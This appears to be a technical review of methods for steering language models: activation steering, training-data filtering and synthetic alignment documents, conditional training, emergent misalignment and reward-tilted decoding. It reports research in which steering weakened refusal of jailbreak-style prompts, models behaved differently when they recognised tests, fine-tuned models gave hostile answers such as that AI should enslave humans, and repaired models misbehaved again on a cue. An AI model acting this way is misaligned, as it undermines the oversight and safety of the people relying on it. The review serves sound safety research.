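The first unit of steering strength raises alignment by 23 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. Increasing the strength from 4 to 8 raises alignment by another 5 points and lowers accuracy by another 26.

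The theorem sets an upper limit on helpfulness, which implies that strong steering must do harm. Unlike the example, it doesn't show that weak steering is harmless. The evidence for that comes from experiments with two versions of Llama 2 13B. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, had not fallen far. Coding performance peaked near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

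The shapes of the curves matched the theory, but Wolf and colleagues had to fit the constants to the data. For the alignment curve, they needed values from 0.5 to 3, while estimates from the activations ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. A developer would therefore still have to find the useful range by testing rather than predict it from the theory.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning can also add a behaviour, so steering's side effects should be compared with theirs. Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on 500 concepts with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used each method to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the models' answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

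The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table averages their results over two layers, or sets of concepts, per model.

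| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The simple difference between averages did poorly, and prompting did clearly better than the other methods on the larger model. Making the vectors larger always made the output less relevant to the instruction, which fits the tradeoff in the theory.

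A vector that detects a concept in a model's activations may not make the model write about that concept when used for steering. Linear probes, for example, scored 0.94 out of 1 at telling whether a passage contained a concept, but only 0.10 out of 2 at steering. This is a reason to be cautious about Wolf and colleagues' stronger assumption, which they defend partly on the ground that steering vectors separate good examples from bad ones.

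The same distinction explains some of the poor results for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features both by the text that activates them and by their effect on the model's output, and finds that few features score high on both. Choosing features by their effect on output nearly tripled the steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the strength for each feature separately. Their scores came close to the published LoRA results but stayed below prompting. The comparison with LoRA slightly favours their method, because their labels were simpler than the original ones and prompting also did better with them.

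Heyman and Vandeputte report that their token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on the same benchmark. A larger test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), makes that result look less decisive. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using 15 measures that include mathematics, social bias and refusal. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

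Methods that train their vectors generally did better than those that only subtract averages. When the tests switched from English to four other languages, the intended effect often remained, but answers became less fluent and less relevant.

Prompting has an advantage in all these tests because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Adding the Golden Gate Bridge to unrelated answers is also an odd task, and success at it is weak evidence about safety. Still, the results show that a developer who can write a prompt should try that first. Steering lets the developer adjust the strength continuously, and it produces stronger effects than prompting if the side effects are acceptable.

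### Side effects on related behaviour

Steering can change a behaviour close to its target while leaving fluency and exam scores intact. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for this when steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models. Besides the target, they measured general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of harmful requests accompanied by text meant to get round the model's safeguards. Their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the steering vectors would preserve proper refusals.

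These are the results for difference in means, in percent, before and after steering:

| Model | Answers harmless requests | MMLU accuracy | Safe on harmful requests | Safe under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

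A developer who checked only the first three columns would probably approve most of these vectors. The changes in general knowledge are within the margin of error. But safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. One method removes the vector's component along the direction for genuine refusal, and safety still fell with it, though by less in most models. Steering for a harmless purpose can therefore weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

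Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation. In Qwen, harmful requests with adversarial text produced activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encouraged it to answer these. They found a similar pattern when steering models to rely on documents supplied by the user. The models followed relevant documents more faithfully, but they also made more mistakes when the documents were irrelevant or misleading.

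Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested side effects more broadly, using 17 datasets covering seven areas. They steered three models with five methods, one target at a time, and measured the changes on the non-target datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change across those datasets. If four datasets change by 6, 0, 0 and −8 points, entanglement is 5 points. Improvements and losses both increase entanglement, so it measures unpredictability rather than damage.

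Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case. It changed social behaviour most, including flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation, and the worst decline reached 76 percent. Some changes had no obvious connection with the target. For example, steering against hallucination (made-up or unsupported answers) shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Four of the five methods also made hallucination worse in Gemma on average.

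Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit side effects. The first was to discard any vector that shifted the token distribution too far on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, was as effective as steering without the KL check when the target was the model's response to harmful requests, and it caused much less entanglement. It worked poorly for social bias, probably because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the program steered too often.

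In practice a developer would choose one steering strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering still works under that restriction. The researchers fixed each method's strength on separate data, then checked in turn whether it controlled the target behaviour, preserved general ability and still worked when the wording or format of the input changed. All the tests were multiple-choice. Some effects were large. On questions about hallucination, one method based on average differences raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58 to 84 percent, while one based on principal components, the main directions of variation in the activations, lowered it to 28 percent.

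Two methods for steering refusal have full results in four models. Of the eight combinations of method and model, none passed the control test, four preserved general ability and one passed the stress test. The second method is a version of inference-time intervention, but it steers the whole residual stream, so its failures are weak evidence about steering selected attention heads.

The stress verdicts are less informative than they look because they depend on the worst case, which for the difference-based method was always an unusual encoding of the text. With that encoding, the probability of the target answer fell to about 0.5 in all four models, roughly what guessing between two options would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions, and the measure includes no unsteered model for comparison. Gemma 7B, the only model to pass, fell to 0.48, as low as any of the others.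 It passed because it had started at only 0.58 and so kept a larger share of its original score.

### Keeping the text coherent

Several methods from 2026 aim to steer with less damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's method outperformed older steering methods by the widest margin when they compared only highly coherent answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that strong steering of the residual stream quickly makes text less coherent, and proposes steering a few attention heads that control style instead.

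Another approach is to rotate the activation without lengthening it. Adding 5 to the first entry of (3, 4) gives (8, 4) and increases the length from 5 to about 8.9, which may give later layers inputs outside the range they were trained on. Rotating (3, 4) to about (4.5, 2.2) gives the same direction as (8, 4) but keeps the length at 5. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that finds the least disruptive rotation for a chosen amount of steering, and reports a better balance between steering effect and general ability.

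Such methods may well widen the range of useful steering strengths, but coherent text is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. Goyal and Daumé's steered models mostly remained fluent while becoming easier to persuade not to refuse, so a new method also needs to pass tests of related behaviour.

### Steering as an audit tool

Developers also steer models to test them. A model may behave well in a safety test because its activations mark the situation as a test, and the result is then weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. An auditor can build a vector by contrasting transcripts that look like tests with transcripts that look like ordinary use, then subtract it from the model's activations while rerunning the test. If bad behaviour becomes more common, the first result may have depended on the model's awareness of being tested.

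Side effects matter less in research than in a product, because no user relies on the steered text. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly consider steering with features less useful in production, because it is "controlled damage", but still valuable in research as evidence of what a feature does.

The damage can still mislead an auditor, because a vector that happens to weaken refusal would also make bad behaviour more common. An auditor can check for this with a control from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which shuffles the training examples between the two groups before subtracting the averages. This gives a vector built in the same way but without the concept. If subtracting a shuffled vector of the same size has as much effect as subtracting the real one, the audit has found damage rather than test awareness. The control can't rule out that the test transcripts differ from the ordinary ones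 in some other way, such as containing more harmful requests. To rule that out, the auditor needs transcripts that differ only in the signs of a test.

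## How does a change in the training data reach the model's behaviour?

A logit bonus of 1.5 multiplies a token's odds by 4.48 wherever the host applies it, but a training document has no fixed effect that can be calculated this way. Its effect on a token depends on what else is in the corpus, and the change it makes to the weights can affect the model's output in contexts that the document does not mention.

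### Frequencies and shared weights

Pretraining minimises the average loss over the whole corpus. Suppose "The soup was" occurs 1,000 times and "awful" follows it 100 times. If the model gives "awful" a probability of p, the gradients on its score add up to 1,000p − 100, which is zero when p is 0.1. If nothing else constrained the weights, training would make each token's probability equal to its share of the continuations.

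If 100 of 1,000 training sentences end in "awful", deleting 50 of them lowers their share from 10 percent to 5.3 percent (50 in 950). Deleting 50 sentences ending in "hot" instead raises the share to 10.5 percent, although no sentence containing "awful" has changed.

Added text works in a similar way. If new documents make up a share s of the corpus, and a context is r times as common in them as in the rest, the target for the next token becomes

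p′ = (1 − w)·p + w·q, where w = s·r / (1 − s + s·r)

Here p is the token's frequency after that context in the old text, and q is its frequency in the new text. If s is 1 percent, w is 0.01 for a context that is equally common in both, so the new documents barely affect the prediction. For a context 1,000 times as common in the new documents, w is 0.91, and they largely determine the prediction. A small batch of text can therefore strongly change predictions about a rare subject while barely changing those about common ones.

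Counting how often passages occur in the training data explains only some of a model's predictions, because most long passages occur there once or never. For those, the model relies on weights shaped by other text, which can affect its responses to prompts very different from that text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, recount a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, a result that German word frequencies would not have predicted, since the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

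### Removing tokens about medicine

Rathi and Radford chose to filter individual tokens partly because GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had learned basic French from short stretches of French in a few of its English training documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either miss such fragments or discard a lot of harmless text to catch them.

Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in, with biology as the related subject they wanted the models to retain. To label tokens, they took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these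 labels, which could process the full corpus with little compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

The paper compares two ways of filtering tokens labelled as medical. With loss masking, the model still reads each labelled token but isn't trained to predict it. If the first three words of "insert the catheter slowly" were masked, the model would still learn to predict "slowly" from them. Removal also replaces each labelled token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This breaks up the surrounding text, which masking keeps coherent, but gives the model less chance to form a useful representation of the medical words.

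Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical papers. They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the filtered model's training compute to the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

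The factor of 7,000 is only approximate, because it presumably depends on extending the trend line beyond the models that were trained. Compute-optimal training uses compute roughly in proportion to the square of the model's size, so the largest unfiltered model would have used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. The gap between the two methods is large enough that this imprecision probably doesn't affect the comparison.

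Loss on medical text is also a measure that favours filtering, because filtering intervenes directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exams too. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects did not change noticeably, though biology scores fell slightly under token filtering. In free-form answers to common health questions, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to one caption. Answers to ordinary instructions showed no major decline.

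The filtered models still produced medical words but used them badly. One answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. If a host instead masks medical tokens during generation, the model keeps its medical knowledge but can't write the masked words, except perhaps in another spelling.

How much the model learns about the neighbouring subject depends on where the developer sets the classifier's threshold. In 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 percent. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering consistently did better on biology than models trained with document filtering. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate because it catches nearly all the medical text, and a large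 enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, a stricter threshold also lowers performance on all subjects.

Removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, and it slowed an adversary's attempts to teach the model medicine again. It is not known whether any of this holds in much larger models. Rathi and Radford mention that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from material that a search tool puts in its prompt.

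### Adding documents about AI

Internet text includes plenty of writing about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that a model trained on this text learns to expect AIs to behave this way, and so behaves this way itself. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested it by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

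The first version used the unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other non-human intelligences. The third and fourth used the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. The AI took the misaligned action in the third version's documents and the aligned one in the fourth's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

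The test consisted of 4,174 two-option scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5. In a typical scenario, the model must design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or the model's own. Tice and colleagues generated documents for 2,671 of these, an average of about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material.

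The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices, and the average score on seven general benchmarks after post-training. The post-training results use a system prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before post-training, scenarios with documents | Before post-training, scenarios without | After post-training, scenarios with documents | General benchmarks |
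|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 48 |
| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 46 |
| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 45 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The mixture formula provides a possible explanation. Detailed accounts of an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers are rare on the web, so adding a batch of them can largely determine what the model predicts in that context. Filtering leaves almost no text about that situation, so the model has to base its predictions on text about something else.

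The formula does not account for the order of the training data, which had a large effect. Tice and colleagues also added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents in the final 1 percent of base-model training, where they made up half of the text. The share of misaligned choices before post-training rose to 74 percent with misalignment documents, compared with 51 percent when eleven times as many tokens were spread over the whole run. It fell to 1 percent with alignment documents.

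Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed the differences between models without removing them. Oddly, the model with misalignment documents throughout its training ended up better than the unfiltered one, scoring 21 percent against 34 percent (lower is better). One suggestion is that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. This can't fully explain the result, because models that saw such documents only late in training remained worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 to 43 percent.

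The aligned model's 9 percent rate of misaligned choices also depends partly on the system prompt. Without one, the rate was 13 percent, slightly higher than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to safety examples that covered misuse and toxicity rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

General ability fell by an average of 4 points across seven benchmarks, a fairly small loss that they describe as minimal, but it fell by 11 points on two of them, one of grade-school science and one of everyday physical reasoning. The misalignment documents caused an even larger drop on the physical reasoning benchmark, so the loss probably comes from the synthetic text or the reshuffled order of the data rather than from good behaviour itself. Each model was trained only once, so chance could also explain the drops. Adding the alignment documents only in midtraining or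 at the very end lowered the average by 2 points.

The figures for misaligned choices are harder to interpret. A model choosing between two printed options doesn't have to notice a dilemma in the middle of a long task, resist pressure or act on its choice. The midtraining data also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format. Averaging over eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders, reduces the effect of a preference for one letter but doesn't address these problems.

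The documents may also have been too similar to the test. Tice and colleagues wrote them from the scenarios in the first set, and although the second set had no matching documents, the same model wrote its questions on similar subjects. The documents did far better than stories about friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and Tice and colleagues concede that similarity to the test may be the main reason. The low rate on the second set is therefore only weak evidence that the model has a generally trustworthy character.

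Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that one group found the effects of such documents can survive reinforcement learning. It reports that another group found the effects tend to disappear when post-training teaches the model to reason at length, with no clear improvement on realistic conversations or agent tasks. Tice and colleagues used neither reinforcement learning nor long reasoning in their post-training, so theirs was a less demanding test of whether the effects last.

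*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that attaches short first-person reflections, written according to a set of values, to about 10 percent of ordinary pretraining documents. The desired character then appears in documents on many subjects, rather than only in stories about AI.

### Labelling text and choosing the label later

Developers can also keep undesirable text and mark it as undesirable. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could work well in small models. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the corpus, and a program put a "good" tag in front of those above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. The model learned to predict both tags and text in the usual way. To generate text, the researchers started with the good tag and let the model continue.

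The method, called conditional training, uses the same arithmetic as Yang and Klein's classifier-guided decoding. By Bayes' rule, a token's frequency after the good tag is proportional to its ordinary frequency times the share of its sentences that the scorer rated good. Suppose "The soup was" is followed by "hot", "cold" and "awful" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scorer approves 95 percent of the sentences that continue with "hot" or "cold" but only 20 percent of those that continue with "awful". Multiplying gives 0.57, 0.285 and 0.02, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. Conditional training puts this correction in the model's weights, so generation needs only the good tag in the prompt and no separate classifier.

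Korbak and colleagues tested the idea on toxicity, personal data and Python code style, using models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Their toxicity score, the average probability a classifier gave that a generated passage was toxic, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with tags. On toxicity and code style, conditional training was the best of the five methods they compared at balancing fewer undesirable outputs with closeness to GPT-3's text, their measure of general ability. On personal data, no other method beat it on both counts. Filtering scored better only on code style. Tagging from the start of pretraining reduced toxicity far more than introducing the tags in later fine-tuning.

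The same classifier assigned the toxicity tags and scored the results, so any kind of toxic text it failed to recognise would have gone untagged in the training data and uncounted in the results. The models are also tiny by current standards. Later projects that extend the approach include *Safety Pretraining*, which uses a warning tag, and work by Castillo and colleagues, which uses 844 labels.

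Conditional training also relies on a small amount of masking during decoding. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which describes the same experiments, explains that for toxicity and personal data the researchers set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, so that the model could not switch to the bad tag halfway through. For code they blocked only the bad tag, and the model could produce a new good tag before each line. Anyone who can put the bad tag in the prompt can still ask for undesirable text.

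### Broad effects of narrow data

In these examples the developer wanted the change to spread, but it can also spread when nobody wants it to. Betley et al. (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers included malicious advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

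In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with zero before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

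In control experiments, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them, but did not make it hostile in other conversations. The same insecure code also caused no broad misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. The model learned to predict identical code tokens with or without the request, so the effect must depend on what the code implies in context. Developers now use this dependence on context in a technique called inoculation prompting.

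Other data can cause the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers without the instructions. The second model also became misaligned, mainly on questions formatted like the training examples. Other groups have trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and dangerous sports recommendations, and found misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, so post-training isn't the cause.

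Stopping training early does not solve the problem. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the coding task kept improving after signs of misalignment had appeared, and at no stage of training did the model have the full skill without the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules and also found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

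### Why narrow data spreads

Marks and colleagues explain the effect through the characters a model learns to imitate. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by real and fictional people, and post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant. An answer in the fine-tuning data is then evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than an average programmer, so training on answers that contain such flaws also makes other malicious behaviour more likely.

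Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how quickly this could happen. Suppose a careful assistant is initially 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and the malicious one is ten times as likely as the careful one to hide a flaw in the code. After three examples with hidden flaws, the two are equally likely, and after six, the malicious one is 1,000 times as likely. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so no number of examples would change the odds between them. Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, and real models need far more than six examples, but this picture accounts for the result of the control experiment with requested flaws.

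Evidence from inside the models supports this view. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features associated with misaligned characters, and one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation. They averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order), compared with −0.07 in the original models. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that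 activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

Li and colleagues report two results that fit poorly with the idea of a single evil character. Rewriting medical advice as code, with the same content, weakened the effect considerably. The directions in activation space that they extracted from differently trained models were also not always similar. In one Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

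The correlation of −0.73 should be discounted somewhat. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Both choices make a correlation look stronger, though many other layers showed a similar pattern. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. In the fourth, insecure code, nearness and open-endedness were not strongly linked.

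Distance is good at predicting which prompts the damage will reach. It explains less about why insecure code turns a model hostile, or why a request for the flaw prevents this, and the account in terms of character explains both better. But Li and colleagues' results count against a complete switch of character, because models that they only prompted to be evil showed no trend with distance. The most plausible account at present combines the two: narrow data makes a harmful character more likely, mostly in contexts that the original model already represents as similar to that data.

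That judgement rests on incomplete evidence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the support for each explanation comes from a different mix of data, models and training methods, so we can't use the results to choose between them. Measurement is also a problem, because many studies rely on a few dozen questions or fewer. The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong.

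Emergent misalignment seems easier to repair than to prevent. The alignment documents of Tice and colleagues did not protect their models against it, whereas Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. But a repaired model may pass the usual tests and still be misaligned. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some countermeasures only hid the problem, and the models misbehaved again when a prompt contained the right cue.

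## Can decoding reproduce what training would have done?

Fine-tuning can have effects that are hard to foresee and undo, so a developer may prefer to produce the intended effect during generation. This is possible in principle for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a standard form of post-training, because the ideal result of the training is a distribution that has a formula and that a decoder can sample from.

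### One target, two routes

Reinforcement learning with no penalty has a poor optimum. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, a model that maximises average reward gives only its highest-scoring answer, every time. Developers therefore subtract the KL divergence from the reference model and maximise

λ · E[r(y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

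Here p is the reference model's distribution over whole answers, q is the new one, r(y) is the reward of answer y, and λ sets the strength. The best possible q is

q\*(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This operation is called tilting, because it shifts probability smoothly towards answers with higher rewards.

The proof starts by taking logarithms of the formula, which gives λ · r(y) = log q\*(y) − log p(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the log p terms and leaves log Z − KL(q ‖ q\*). Log Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* alone maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and uses the result to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights can't be accessed.

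Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this view, choosing a target distribution is a separate problem from reaching it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model's distribution as close as possible to q\*, while decoding draws samples from q\* or something like it. The simplest exact decoder draws a complete answer, keeps it with probability exp(λ(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the average number of draws is at most 7.4 when the strength λ is 2, but can reach 22,000 when λ is 10.

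Training can also fail on a task where guided decoding succeeds. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, which works 20 percent of the time when there are five paths. Two post-training methods did no better than this, and a third reduced accuracy to zero. Using a trained scorer to guide the unchanged model raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent.

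### What the next token depends on

Drawing complete answers until one passes is slow, so many decoders steer token by token. Adding up the target probabilities of all answers that begin with a given token shows how to do this exactly:

q\*(token) ∝ p(token) · E[exp(λ · r)]

The average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer after that token. The exact logit bonus is therefore the logarithm of the expected exponentiated reward. Mudgal and colleagues instead use λ times the expected reward.

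Suppose the reference model chooses tokens A and B equally often. After A, the answer earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and after B it always earns 0.5. Both tokens have an expected reward of 0.5, so the expected-reward rule leaves A at 50 percent. At a strength of 2, the exact weights are (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19 for A and e ≈ 2.72 for B, which puts A at 61 percent. The table shows the resulting percentages for whole answers.

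| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Expected-reward rule | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 1 | 25 | 44 | 53 |
| A, bad ending | 0 | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 39 |

A is worth more than its expected reward because the decoder can steer again after choosing it and favour the good ending. The exact tilt gives an average reward of 0.73 at a divergence of 0.22 nats, and the expected-reward rule gives 0.69 at 0.16 nats. Their combined objectives differ by only 0.02. In cases like this, the token-by-token restriction that Mudgal and colleagues accept lowers the objective only slightly.

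Steering by expected reward can do much worse than the exact rule. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a safe branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while a risky branch gives 1 with a probability of 5 percent and 0 otherwise. If the branches start out equally likely, the expected-reward rule at a strength of 10 picks the safe branch 62 percent of the time, and this share approaches 100 percent as the strength increases. At the same strength of 10, the exact rule picks the risky branch 99.8 percent of the time and then nearly always reaches the ending with reward 1.

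The expected-reward rule can also steer too hard. When an answer is either right or wrong, the exact weight of a token is 1 − s + s·e^λ, where s is the chance that the reference model will finish correctly after that token and λ is the steering strength. If one token always leads to a correct answer and another does so half the time, then at λ = 10 the exact rule multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 2, while the expected-reward rule multiplies them by 148.

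That may explain much of what Zhou and colleagues found when they guided 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter scorer. Their exact rule was slightly more accurate than the expected-reward rule and reduced divergence by more than half. On grade-school arithmetic, Llama 3 scored 69.1 percent alone, 77.8 percent with the expected-reward rule and 78.4 percent with the exact rule. Divergence was 6.39 with the expected-reward rule and 2.65 with the exact rule. On harder competition problems, Llama 3.1 scored 43.9, 45.3 and 46.7 percent in the same order, with divergences of 26.8 and 8.69. However, their scorer also learned from partly steered text and used a different training loss, so the formula may not account for all of the improvement.

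### Moving a decoder's results into the weights

A decoder can improve reasoning without an external reward by using the model's own log-probability for an answer as the reward. Tilting by this reward raises every answer's probability to the power α = 1 + λ and renormalises. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) approximates this "power distribution" with a long series of proposed revisions, and on single attempts it performed about as well as a leading reinforcement learning algorithm. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports smaller gains on a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which suggests that power sampling and reinforcement learning partly do the same thing.

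Lowering the temperature takes little compute, but it sharpens each token's distribution separately, so it doesn't give the same result as raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power α. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and that A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. For α = 2, the corresponding temperature of 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31 percent. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities of whole answers gives A 82 percent, because each of B's ten answers starts with a probability of only 0.06. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that the gap between the two methods depends on how spread out the continuations are, which can't be determined from the next-token probabilities.

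They also trained this effect into the weights by fine-tuning the model on power-sampled answers to 500 mathematics problems. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, in percent, on a separate set of 500 problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuned on power samples | 64.3 | 72.2 | not reported |

The fine-tuned model at low temperature did about as well as power sampling from the original model, without the slow search. But low temperature alone had already produced most of the gain, so the theoretical difference between token-level and answer-level sharpening mattered less here than in the toy example.

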